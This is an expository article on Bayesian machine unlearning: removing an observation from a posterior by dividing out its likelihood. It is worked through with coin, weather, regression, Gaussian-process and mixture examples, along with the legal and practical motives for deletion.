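# Removing an observation from a Bayesian model by dividing out its likelihood

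## What does it mean to remove an observation from a Bayesian model?

Bayesian inference is a branch of statistics that expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them as data come in. A Bayesian model describes how some process generates data, using one or more unknown quantities (the parameters), and assigns a probability to each value the parameters might have. To update the model on an observation, we multiply these probabilities by a factor that depends on the observation. In principle, we can remove the observation by dividing by the same factor.

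Most machine-learning models have no similarly simple way to remove an observation. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can find a single training example in a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. Removal usually means training a new model without the example. The search for ways to get the same result with less computation is called machine unlearning, a term that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang.

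### Learning as multiplication

In a simple example, a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time. The parameter, often written θ, indicates which of the two it is. Before any toss, the two possibilities seem equally likely, so the *prior*, or starting belief, gives each a probability of 0.5.

The *likelihood* is the probability that the model assigns to an observation for a given value of θ. If the coin is fair, a head and a tail each have probability 0.5; if it is biased, a head has probability 0.8 and a tail 0.2. Because the observation stays fixed while θ varies, the likelihoods need not sum to one (for a head they sum to 1.3).

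Bayes' rule combines the two. Multiply the prior probability of each value of θ by the likelihood, then rescale so that the results sum to one. This gives the *posterior*, the belief after the data:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)

The bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula leaves out the rescaling. To rescale, one divides by the average of the likelihood over all values of θ, weighted by current belief. This average is the probability the model gave to the data before they were observed, called the *predictive probability*. For a head on the first toss, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

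To keep the arithmetic easy with several tosses, we also assume that they are *conditionally independent* given θ, meaning that if we knew which coin it was, earlier tosses would not help us predict later ones. Earlier tosses do help while the coin is unknown, because two heads make the biased coin more probable and so raise the predictive probability of a third head from 0.65 to 0.716. Under conditional independence, the likelihood of a series of tosses is the product of the likelihoods of the single tosses, so each observation contributes its own factor to the posterior.

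### Deletion as division

Now split the data into the *deleted data*, which someone wants out of the model, and the *retained data*, which stay. The posterior from both together is the *full posterior*. Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, describe unlearning as Bayes' rule in reverse:

p(θ | retained) ∝ p(θ | all) / p(deleted | θ)

The left-hand side is the *retained-data posterior*, the distribution that the same prior and likelihood would give from the retained data alone. *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2020) also gives the missing constant, p(deleted | retained), which is the predictive probability of the deleted data under a model fitted only to the retained data. Using p(deleted | θ) as the divisor assumes that the deleted and retained data are independent given θ. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho,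 Rue and Filippone, 2026) proves that division is the right rule in general, with p(deleted | θ, retained) as the divisor when the observations depend on one another even given θ.

Suppose three tosses come up heads, heads, tails. The likelihood of this sequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under the fair coin and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the biased coin. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability of the biased coin is 0.128 / (0.125 + 0.128) = 0.506. This is close to the prior of 0.5 because the two heads favour the biased coin and the tail nearly cancels their effect.

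Then someone asks for the tail to go.

| | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior (heads, heads, tails) | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| Likelihood of the tail | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Posterior divided by likelihood | 0.988 | 2.530 |
| The same, rescaled to sum to one | 0.281 | 0.719 |
| Posterior from heads, heads alone | 0.281 | 0.719 |

The last two rows agree exactly, since starting afresh from two heads also gives 0.64 / (0.25 + 0.64). The constant is the one that the formula of Nguyen and colleagues requires. The two quotients sum to 3.518, and 1 / 3.518 = 0.284, which is the probability of a tail after two heads (0.281 × 0.5 + 0.719 × 0.2).

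The division used only the full posterior and the tail, not the two heads. Not needing the retained data is much of the method's practical appeal. Nguyen and colleagues consider retained data so large that retraining on them would take too much computation, and Rawat and colleagues assume that the retained data are no longer available. But whoever wants to delete the tail must still have it, or at least know what it was, to divide by its likelihood.

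### Deletion is not contrary evidence

Removing an observation differs from adding an opposite one. Removing the tail raises the posterior probability of the biased coin from 0.506 to 0.719, while keeping the tail and adding a fourth toss that lands heads raises it only to 0.621.

Each head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Deleting the tail undoes the tail's factor of 0.4, so it multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Observing two more heads has nearly the same effect, multiplying the odds by 2.56 and giving a posterior of 0.724, but no whole number of heads gives a factor of exactly 2.5.

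In other models the gap is wider. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) describes a deletion method for linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. In that model new data can only reduce the uncertainty of the posterior and a valid deletion can only increase it, so no new observation, however contrary, can stand in for a deletion. (The coin is less orderly. Deleting the tail leaves the model *more* certain than it was, since the tail was what held the posterior near one half.)

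### Exact and approximate removal

The target of every method is the retained-data posterior, and *exact removal* is deletion whose result equals that posterior. Definitions from outside Bayesian statistics are similar. For a randomized learning procedure, *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) calls an unlearning algorithm exact if and only if the models it produces have the same distribution as models retrained without the deleted data. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses the same criterion and describes it as particularly stringent.

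These definitions compare distributions because ordinary training produces a different model each time. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, and therefore the final weights. A Bayesian posterior is already a distribution over parameters, so we can compare the two posteriors directly.

*Approximate removal* is deletion whose result is only close to what retraining on the retained data would give. *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-based Bayesian Inference* (2022) measures closeness with the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. A deletion counts as approximate removal if the divergence between its result and the distribution from retraining is at most a chosen ε.

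In the coin example, if someone claimed to have deleted the tail but did nothing, the divergence would be about 0.101 (in natural logarithms). If they added a head instead, it would be about 0.022. Dividing out the tail's likelihood makes it zero. With ε set at 0.05, adding a head would therefore count as a successful removal even though the tail is still in the data, which is a reason to ask what ε was before accepting such a claim.

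Exact removal is possible when the parameters are discrete, as in the coin example, because we can do the division directly. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it is also fairly simple in conjugate models, where the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. Nobody can compute the full posterior of a neural network exactly, so we would have to divide an approximate posterior by an exact likelihood. This is riskier, and Rawat and colleagues warn that the result may not be a probability distribution.

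Bogen and colleagues avoid the term "exact unlearning" because a reader could take it to mean that such methods perfectly unlearn anything one likes. That worry seems fair, because exact removal matches retraining on the retained data. If the retrained model would still make an unwelcome prediction, so will the model after deletion.

### Why anyone wants this

Most early work on unlearning had a legal motive. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. According to the European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), this is one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights. A person needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and an organisation can refuse under any of five exceptions.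 One exception covers research and statistical work that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, which could plausibly include a good deal of Bayesian modelling.

Bogen and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers often assume the right extends from stored data to models trained on them, but that this is still very much under debate. If it does, requiring a whole model to be erased because one person out of thousands has asked would be an extreme reading, which is why there is interest in removing only that person's contribution.

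Another reason to remove an observation is that the data are bad. The model's owner may learn only after training that a sensor was faulty or that an attacker planted records to corrupt the model. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model may well memorise this label, which it would never have predicted without training on that example. Removing bad data makes the model better, whereas fulfilling an erasure request may well make it slightly worse.

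Statisticians also use this operation in model checking, where the removal is temporary. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests how well a model predicts an observation it did not learn from, and repeats the test for every observation. With a thousand observations, this takes a thousand refits, unless one can get each retained-data posterior by dividing that observation's likelihood out of the full posterior. Montcho and colleagues treat cross-validation and machine unlearning as two applications of the same operation, and the approximations that statisticians developed for cross-validation also apply to unlearning.

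The last motive is that some results may be too hazardous to keep. Triantafillou and colleagues list several recent attempts to remove knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and Bogen and colleagues quote a 2024 international scientific report that describes unlearning as a way to help remove such capabilities. A laboratory might decide for the same reason to remove one of its measurements from the model it uses to plan experiments.

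### The contribution and the knowledge

People with these different motives do not all have the same aim, and Triantafillou and colleagues propose two terms to distinguish their aims. *Untraining* removes the influence of particular examples, and its standard of comparison is a model trained on everything except those examples. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes the concept or behaviour that the examples represent, and its standard is a model trained without any examples of it, including those not listed for deletion.

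Triantafillou and colleagues count privacy requests and mislabelled records as untraining problems, and dangerous knowledge as an unlearning problem. Corrupted data is an untraining problem if the owner has found every corrupted record, and an unlearning problem if some are still hidden. They cite experiments in which algorithms built for the first case failed catastrophically in the second.

Dividing out an observation's likelihood is untraining. It removes what that observation contributed and keeps whatever the remaining data support. Suppose the coin has landed heads 80 times in 100 tosses, which puts the odds on the biased coin at about 235 million to one. Dividing out one of the heads exactly removes that toss from the model, but the odds are still about 147 million to one. To bring the odds down to roughly even, so that they favor neither hypothesis about the coin, someone would have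 to delete 41 of the 80 heads.

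## Why is division the right rule, and what does it require?

The shortest argument for division is that it reverses the multiplication in Bayes' rule. Montcho and colleagues also derive the rule in two longer ways. In one, they treat deletion as a problem of accounting for information, and in the other, they work out which deletion rules give the same answer whether someone removes data in stages or all at once. The second derivation also applies to models that learn without a likelihood.

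### Accounting for information

Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, described inference as a process with two inputs, the prior and the likelihood, and two outputs, the posterior and the predictive probability of the data. He measured the information in each as the average of its logarithm over θ, weighted by a candidate posterior. He then looked for the candidate that brings the output information as close as possible to the input information. The best candidate is the posterior from Bayes' rule, which makes the two amounts equal, so the update neither loses nor adds information.

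Montcho and colleagues run this process in reverse. The inputs are now the full posterior and the predictive probability of all the data, minus the likelihood of the deleted data. The outputs are a candidate q for the belief after deletion and the predictive probability of the retained data. Their deletion loss is the output information minus the input information:

loss(q) = E_q[log q(θ) + log p(retained)] − E_q[log p(θ | all) + log p(all) − log p(deleted | θ)]

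Here E_q is an average over θ with the weights that q gives. Since p(all) = p(retained) × p(deleted | retained), the terms combine into a single KL divergence:

loss(q) = KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ | all) × p(deleted | retained) / p(deleted | θ) )

Therefore, the only candidate with zero loss is the retained-data posterior, which is the full posterior divided by the likelihood of the deleted data and rescaled. Before rescaling, the quotients sum to 1 / p(deleted | retained), so they must be multiplied by p(deleted | retained), the normalising constant that Nguyen and colleagues gave.

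In the coin example, the quotients sum to 3.518. If someone leaves the full posterior unchanged, log q(θ) and log p(θ | all) cancel in the loss. This leaves log 3.518 = 1.258 plus the average log-likelihood of the tail, which is −1.157. The loss is 0.101, the same divergence we found earlier for a person who claims to have deleted the tail but did nothing.

Two comments printed with Zellner's article give reason to question how much the accounting adds. Solomon Kullback pointed out that Zellner's criterion was already a KL divergence, so the result was immediate and Zellner's longer proof was unnecessary. The deletion loss is also a KL divergence, so the same point applies to it. José Bernardo doubted that the average log-likelihood measures information about anything, since the axioms of information theory lead to log-probabilities. Zellner replied that in an example using the normal distribution,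 the quantity does track how spread out the likelihood is. Bernardo's doubt applies equally to deletion, where the same term appears with the opposite sign, but it doesn't affect the division rule, which follows from Bayes' rule without the accounting. The loss itself is more useful, because it ranks imperfect candidates when we can't represent the exact answer.

### Learning from a loss instead of a likelihood

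Some models have no likelihood to divide by. A person who wants to estimate a median income may not want to model the whole distribution of incomes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss, such as the distance between the proposed median and an observed income, and update by

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

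The learning rate w controls how much the data count relative to the prior. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and w is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The general method is called generalized Bayes.

Bissiri and colleagues justify the formula by requiring coherence, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same belief as updating on both together. They assume the new belief minimises the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and prove that coherence requires the penalty to be a KL divergence.

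Montcho and colleagues impose the matching requirement on deletion: removing two observations in turn must give the same belief as removing both at once. The belief after deletion now *maximises* the expected loss on the deleted data, minus a penalty for moving away from the current belief. Within a broad class of penalties, only multiples of the KL divergence satisfy the requirement. The proof needs only two hypotheses. When observations are deleted in turn, the ratios of new to old probabilities multiply while the losses add. The slope of the penalty must therefore turn products into sums. The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, and a logarithmic slope gives the KL divergence.

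A different penalty can fail by making the result depend on whether observations are removed one at a time or together. Suppose the biased coin currently has probability 0.5 and we want to remove two tails. If the penalty is the average squared relative change in probability (the chi-squared divergence), removing the tails one at a time gives the biased coin a probability of 0.723, and removing them together gives 0.729. Division multiplies the coin's odds by 2.5 for each tail and gives 0.862 either way.

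Coherence does not determine the deletion rate, the factor by which we multiply a loss when removing it. Montcho and colleagues require that deleting all the data return the prior, which makes the deletion rate equal to the learning rate. If deletion must undo learning for every possible prior, that requirement alone determines the whole rule, because any belief from which a loss can be divided out is the result of updating some prior on that loss. The coherence theorem is then mainly a reason to regard the KL penalty as more than a convenient choice.

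*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that a loss-based posterior is a belief about an unknown quantity only in special cases, and is otherwise better understood as an optimal rule for choosing actions at random. Deletion works under either reading, but the normalizing constant, which is the sum of the quotients, is no longer one over a predictive probability. With w = 1, adding log 10 to the deleted observation's loss at every θ makes this sum ten times larger but leaves the posteriors before and after deletion unchanged.

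### Gibbs algorithms and the size of the dataset

*Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* proves a closely related theorem for machine learning. A Gibbs algorithm chooses its model at random, with probabilities proportional to

Q(θ) × exp(−L(θ) / λ)

Q acts as the prior, and L is the empirical risk, the *average* loss over the training data. The regularisation factor λ determines how close the result stays to Q. These probabilities also minimise the expected risk plus λ times the KL divergence from Q.

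Suppose the algorithm has learned from n0 data points with factor λ0, and n1 of them have to go, leaving n2. The theorem says to find the distribution P that maximises

(expected risk on the deleted data) − (n0 / n1) × λ0 × KL(P ‖ current distribution)

In other words, P should do as badly as it can on the deleted data while staying near the current distribution. The penalty must have exactly the strength given above for the deleted data to end up with no weight. Half that strength gives them negative weight, as large as the positive weight they had before, so the model has in effect trained against them. Reversing the sign of the penalty and minimising the risk instead gives the chosen data more weight. The paper notes that an attacker could use this to increase the influence of outliers.

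The solution matches retraining on the retained data, but with a different regularisation factor:

λ2 = (n0 / n2) × λ0

λ has to change because the loss is averaged over the dataset. In the original distribution, each data point's loss has weight 1 / (n0 λ0), and deletion doesn't change the weights of the retained points. Retraining with λ0 on the smaller dataset would divide by n2 instead of n0, which would give each retained point more weight. Raising λ by a factor of n0 / n2 cancels this increase.

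For the three coin tosses, λ0 = 1/3 gives each toss a weight of one, which is ordinary Bayes. Deleting the tail gives the biased coin its usual posterior probability of 0.719, and retraining on the two heads gives the same result if λ is 1/2. If λ stays at 1/3 during retraining, each head has a weight of 1.5 and the probability is 0.804.

The paper counts a deletion as exact if it matches retraining for *some* positive λ2, so the theorem is correct under that definition. But if the model's owner would have retrained with the same λ, the deletion does not match the retraining they wanted. The owner can correct this by dividing the result by Q, raising the quotient to the power n0 / n2 and multiplying by Q again. With equal priors, this raises the odds of 2.56 to the power 1.5, giving odds of 4.096 and a probability of 0.804. The discrepancy hardly matters when deleting one record in a million,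 but deleting half the data doubles λ.

### The divisor must match the factor that went in

Dividing by a likelihood removes an observation only if the same factor was multiplied in. Statisticians sometimes *temper* a likelihood by raising it to a power w below one, so that the data count for less. Zellner had already suggested, in his reply to the comments, that one might weight the prior and the likelihood differently if their quality differed. Removing an observation with a tempered likelihood requires dividing by that likelihood raised to the same power w.

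If w is 0.5 for all three tosses, the full posterior odds on the biased coin are 1.012. The tail contributed a factor of √0.4 = 0.632, and dividing by this gives odds of 1.6, or a probability of 0.615, which matches the result from two tempered heads alone. Dividing by the untempered 0.4 gives a probability of 0.717, which is too high because 0.4 is the square of the tail's tempered factor, so the division removes the tail twice.

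The same mistake can happen without tempering. If a clerical error causes the ordinary deletion to run twice, the probability that the coin is biased rises from 0.506 to 0.719 and then to 0.865. The last number looks plausible because some set of tosses could have produced a value close to it. The model's owner therefore needs a record of which observations are still in the model and how each one was added.

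Dividing out an observation's term does not remove all of its influence if the power w was calculated from the data. One of several methods that Bissiri and colleagues suggest for choosing w uses the spread of the observations. For a squared-error loss, it gives w = 1 / (2s²), where s² is the sample variance. If the observations are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the variance is 16.7 and w is 0.03. Without the 10, the variance is 1 and w would be 0.5. Dividing out the 10 with w = 0.03 removes its own term exactly, but the other three observations are still weighted by 0.03 instead of 0.5. Ignoring the prior, the resulting posterior is about four times as wide as it would be after retraining.

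### Dependent observations

Finding the divisor p(deleted | θ, retained) takes care when observations depend on one another even given θ. In a simple weather model, for example, each day is dry or wet. Under one hypothesis, each day has a 50% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, and under the other, called persistence, the chance is 90%. The first day is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the two hypotheses start with equal probability.

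Suppose the weather on three days is recorded as dry, wet, dry. Both changes are evidence against the persistence hypothesis and reduce its probability to 0.038. Someone then finds that the middle reading was faulty and asks for it to be removed.

If the first and third days are dry and the middle one is unknown, persistence has a probability of 0.621, because two dry days with a gap between them are mild evidence that the weather persists. Dividing out a wet middle day should give the same result. The obvious divisor, the probability of a wet day after a dry one (0.1 under persistence and 0.5 otherwise), wrongly gives 0.167, because the factor for the third day also depends on the wet day.

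The correct divisor is the probability of a wet middle day given dry days on *both* sides. This is 0.01 / 0.82 = 0.012 under persistence and 0.5 otherwise, and dividing by it does give 0.621. Computing the divisor therefore requires some of the retained data, but in a chain like this one, only the neighbouring days.

For observations with a joint normal distribution, Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2018), in *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation for Bayesian non-factorized normal and Student-t models*, give an efficient formula. Let μ be the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix, both for a given θ, and let K be the inverse of Σ (its precision matrix). Given θ and all the other observations, observation i has a normal distribution with

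mean = y_i − [K(y − μ)]_i / K_ii  and  variance = 1 / K_ii

For example, suppose two observations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the first is 1, the formula gives the second a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, whatever its observed value.

The direct method inverts a separate matrix for each observation one might leave out. The formula needs only one inversion for each value of θ, which reduces the work by a factor of roughly 1,000 when there are 1,000 observations. Bürkner and colleagues developed the formula for cross-validation, but it gives exactly the divisor that deletion requires.

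If the observations depend on each other, one can often give each its own hidden variable, so that they become independent once the hidden variables are known. Bürkner and colleagues warn that this can make the calculation unstable. If the prior on a hidden variable is weak, that variable's posterior depends heavily on the one observation we want to leave out.

### Zero likelihoods

A likelihood of zero eliminates a hypothesis, and division cannot restore its probability. Suppose there is a third possible coin, with heads on both sides, and all three coins start with equal probability.

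| | Fair | Biased | Two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior (heads, heads, tails) | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0 |
| Likelihood of the tail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Posterior divided by likelihood | 0.988 | 2.530 | 0/0 |
| Posterior from heads, heads alone | 0.132 | 0.339 | 0.529 |

The tail rules out the two-headed coin. Deleting the tail should make that coin the most probable of the three, but the full posterior gives it probability zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. If a program treats the result as zero, it gives the other two coins 0.281 and 0.719. These are in the right proportion to each other, but the two-headed coin is still ruled out, and only the deleted toss could have ruled it out.

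The theorems assume that the likelihood is not zero. Montcho and colleagues define the division only where the likelihood is positive, and *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* allows only finite losses, which rules out a likelihood of zero because it corresponds to an infinite loss.

The normalising constant can be used to check the division. Under the three-coin model, the probability of a tail after two heads is 0.134, so the quotients should sum to 7.47. The two that can be calculated sum to 3.518, which is 47% of that total, and the missing 53% belongs to the two-headed coin. However, the check requires the tail's predictive probability given the retained data, which someone who has kept only the full posterior does not have.

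Recovering the lost hypothesis requires a stored copy of its prior probability, which is enough if the tail was the only toss. Otherwise, it also requires the likelihood of the retained tosses under that hypothesis. A program could store, for each hypothesis, the product of all the nonzero factors and a count of the zeros. Deleting the tail would then reduce the two-headed coin's count from one to zero and make its stored product usable again.

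Zero likelihoods are common in models with hard limits. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, and the readings are 2, 3 and 9. The reading of 9 gives every maximum below 9 a posterior probability of zero. If that reading turns out to be a sensor fault, retraining without it would allow any maximum from 3 upward, but division leaves the maximums between 3 and 9 at zero.

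Rounding can also turn a positive probability into zero. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. After 2,000 heads in a row, the fair coin's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁸, which the computer stores as zero. Deleting all 2,000 heads would then leave that probability at zero instead of returning it to its prior value. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this.

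### What has to stay on file

Dividing out an observation requires its likelihood, but not necessarily the observation itself. In the coin example, the ratio of the two likelihoods is enough, because rescaling removes any common factor. The values 5 and 2 work as well as 0.5 and 0.2. In a model with many parameters, the likelihood is a function of all of them, and the simplest way to store that function is usually to keep the observation.

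The record also has to be correct. If the file lists the tail as a head, dividing by the likelihood of a head lowers the probability that the coin is biased from 0.506 to 0.390, when it should rise to 0.719. The result is a valid posterior for one head and one tail, so the error would be hard to notice from the model alone. Keeping accurate records for later deletion also creates a privacy problem, since the organisation must keep the data that someone may ask it to erase.

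## In which models can an observation be removed exactly?

In some models, the posterior depends on the data only through a few totals, such as the number of heads and the number of tails. Deleting an observation from such a model means subtracting its share from each total, which takes the same time whether the model has learned from a hundred observations or a billion. The models for which this works best belong to a class called exponential families, which includes the normal, Poisson and gamma distributions as well as the coin toss. In all of them, the likelihood of an observation y has the form

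p(y | θ) = h(y) × exp( η(θ) · T(y) − A(θ) )

Here T(y) is a short list of numbers computed from the observation, and η(θ) is an equally long list of weights that depend on θ. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one, and h(y) cancels in rescaling because it does not involve θ.

Multiplying the likelihoods of n observations adds their exponents, so the product depends on the data only through n and the sum of the T(y). These are the model's *sufficient statistics*. A conjugate prior has the same form, with starting values τ and ν in place of the sum and the count. Adding the n observations changes these values to τ + ΣT(y) and ν + n, and dividing out one observation subtracts T(y) from the first and 1 from the second. With other priors, the sufficient statistics still determine the posterior, but we may need numerical integration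 to compute it.

### Counts

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1. The conjugate prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a / (a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds one to a, and each tail adds one to b.

After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.667. To delete a head, we divide by its likelihood, which is θ:

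θ⁷(1−θ)³ / θ = θ⁶(1−θ)³

This is Beta(7, 4), with a mean of 0.636, and 6 heads in 9 tosses would have given the same posterior.

Mistaken deletions are as hard to notice here as in the two-coin example. If someone keeps deleting heads, no deletion fails until the eighth, which gives Beta(0, 4). That is not a valid distribution, because the area under its density is infinite.

Cao and Yang (2015) turned this kind of subtraction into a general method in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They rewrite a learning algorithm so that it uses the data only through a small number of sums, and save the sums with the model. To forget an observation, they subtract its terms from the sums and recompute the model.

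One of their examples is the naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features of an item as independent once its label is known. Suppose 40 of the programs in the training data are malicious, and 30 of those contain a certain command and 10 contain another. The classifier estimates the probabilities of the two commands in malicious programs as 30/40 = 0.75 and 10/40 = 0.25. If we delete a malicious program that contained only the first command, the estimates become 29/39 = 0.744 and 10/39 = 0.256. The second estimate changes too because both are divided by the number of malicious programs. A prior on these probabilities would add a constant to each count, but we would still subtract the same amounts to delete the program.

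Cao and Yang tested their method on a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that uses naive Bayes. Retraining took 26 hours, while forgetting a sample took just under a second. The speedup was much smaller for LensKit, a recommendation system, where forgetting took 45 seconds and retraining just under five minutes. LensKit's model has an entry for every pair of items, so even updating it from stored sums takes a lot of computation.

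### Means

For a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance, the sufficient statistics are the number of observations and their sum. Suppose the prior on the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the observations are 2, 3 and 10. The prior and each observation contribute a precision (inverse variance) of 1. It is easiest to store the total precision and the precision multiplied by the mean, because both are sums.

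| | Precision | Precision × mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior (2, 3, 10) | 4 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Contribution of the 10 | 1 | 10 | |
| Posterior after deletion | 3 | 5 | 1.667 |

Removing any other observation would have reduced the precision by the same amount. Because the noise variance is fixed in advance, the 10 is as informative as the 2 in this model, even though it looks like an outlier.

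If the noise variance is also unknown, we need a third statistic, the sum of the squared observations. It is 113 here, and deleting the 10 reduces it to 13. The deletion can now narrow the posterior for the mean, because the 10 had inflated the estimate of the noise variance. One conventional prior gives the noise variance an inverse gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, and sets the prior variance of the mean equal to the noise variance. With this prior, the posterior standard deviation of the mean falls from 2.21 to 1.05.

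### Linear regression

In linear regression, each observation has a list x of d inputs and an output y. The model predicts y as a weighted sum of the inputs, xᵀθ, plus normal noise with variance σ². With a normal prior on the weights θ, the posterior is also normal. Its precision is now a d × d matrix Λ, and its mean is Λ⁻¹b, where b is a list of d numbers called the linear term.

Each observation adds xxᵀ/σ² to Λ and xy/σ² to b, where xxᵀ is the table of products of every pair of inputs. Deletion subtracts the same amounts:

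Λ_new = Λ − xxᵀ/σ²  and  b_new = b − xy/σ²

The full table of products is necessary, because someone who stored only averages could not delete an observation correctly. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* gives an example of two datasets in which every output is 1. One has inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0). The datasets have the same sums of inputs, outputs and products xy, but different tables of products and therefore different posteriors.

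To make predictions, we need the covariance matrix V, which is the inverse of Λ. Inverting a d × d matrix from scratch takes a number of steps proportional to d³. But xxᵀ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list. The Sherman–Morrison formula uses this to calculate the new inverse from the old one:

V_new = V + (Vx)(Vx)ᵀ / (σ² − xᵀVx)

The mean m changes in a similar way:

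m_new = m − Vx × (y − xᵀm) / (σ² − xᵀVx)

Estimating a mean is regression with a single input that always equals 1, so we can check the formulas on the example above. In that example, V is 1/4 and m is 3.75. Deleting the observation 10 gives V_new = 1/4 + (1/16)/(3/4) = 1/3 and m_new = 3.75 − (1/4 × 6.25)/(3/4) = 1.667, as before.

Both updates take on the order of d² steps. The experiments in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning* used 768 inputs, so d² is about 590,000 and d³ about 453 million. Refitting from the raw data would also require summing xxᵀ over every retained observation. Deleting r observations together takes on the order of rd² + r³ steps, so the advantage disappears as r approaches d.

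The 768 inputs in those experiments were features computed by a pretrained neural network, and the regression was its final layer. The deletion is exact only for that layer. If someone had trained the rest of the network on the deleted data, the features would still depend on that data.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions rather than over a fixed list of weights. Its *kernel* gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. With n observations, prediction uses the inverse of an n × n matrix C. This matrix contains the kernel's value for each pair of observed inputs, plus the noise variance along the diagonal. In general, no fixed number of sums can replace the data, so the model has to keep every observation.

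Deletion is still exact. The observations have a joint normal distribution, and leaving one out only means leaving out its row and column of C. The remaining difficulty is to get the new inverse without inverting the smaller matrix from scratch. If we put the deleted observation first, we can divide the old inverse into a corner entry ρ, the rest of the first column q, and the remaining block Ξ. The new inverse is then

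Ξ − qqᵀ / ρ

Suppose the model has two readings of the function at the same input, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The readings' covariance matrix C has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and its inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. Deleting the first reading gives 2/3 − (1/9)/(2/3) = 1/2, the correct inverse for a single reading with a total variance of 2.

*Safe Learning-based Gradient-free Model Predictive Control Based on Cross-entropy Method* (2021) uses this formula in a control system that replaces its oldest data point whenever a new one arrives. Each replacement takes on the order of n² steps, whereas a new inversion would take on the order of n³. *Efficient Multiple Incremental Computation for Kernel Ridge Regression with Bayesian Uncertainty Modeling* (2016) extends the formula to groups of points. This requires inverting a matrix with one row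 for each removed point, so recomputing from scratch is faster when more points are removed than kept.

Most of these deletions are made for reasons other than privacy. In *Quality or Quantity?* (2026), several agents with limited storage learn from streams of data. When an agent's storage is full, it can drop its oldest point or use the kernel to choose one that is less relevant to the current state of the system. The same arithmetic would work for removing a point in response to an erasure request.

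### Mixtures

In a mixture model, each observation comes from one of several components, such as normal distributions with different means, but we don't know which. The posterior is a sum over every possible assignment of observations to components. With two components and 100 observations, there are about 10³⁰ assignments, so we can't compute the full posterior directly. Once we fix an assignment, however, each component can be a conjugate model with its own totals.

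The *collapsed Gibbs sampler* uses this fact to draw assignments at random from the posterior. It goes through the observations repeatedly and treats each one as follows, according to *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021):

1. Subtract the observation's statistics from its current component.
2. Compute how probable the observation is under each component, given the other observations there, and weight the result by the component's size.
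3. Draw a new component with these probabilities and add the statistics to it.

Suppose the observations 2, 3 and 10 are in one component and 9 and 11 are in another, with the same priors and noise as in the earlier example. Without the 10, the first component has a posterior mean of 1.667, and the second has a posterior mean of 6.667. The 10 is then about 3.2 billion times as probable under the second component as under the first, so the sampler will almost certainly move it to the second. If the sampler had not subtracted the 10 first, the ratio would have been only about 92,000, because the first component's prediction would still have been based partly on the 10.

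*A BGe score for tied-covariance mixtures of Gaussian Bayesian networks* (2025) uses a similar step that can change the number of components. If the removed observation was alone in its component, the sampler deletes the component too. The sampler then assigns the observation to an existing component or a new one.

The sampler therefore deletes an observation exactly at every step, but only from one component under one assignment, and it soon puts the observation back. Leaving the 10 out after the subtraction deletes it permanently but does not immediately give a draw from the retained-data posterior. The sampler assigned the other observations to components while the 10 was present, and the 9 may be in the same component as the 11 partly because of it. The sampler has to keep running without the 10 until the effect of those earlier assignments wears off.

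### Rounding error

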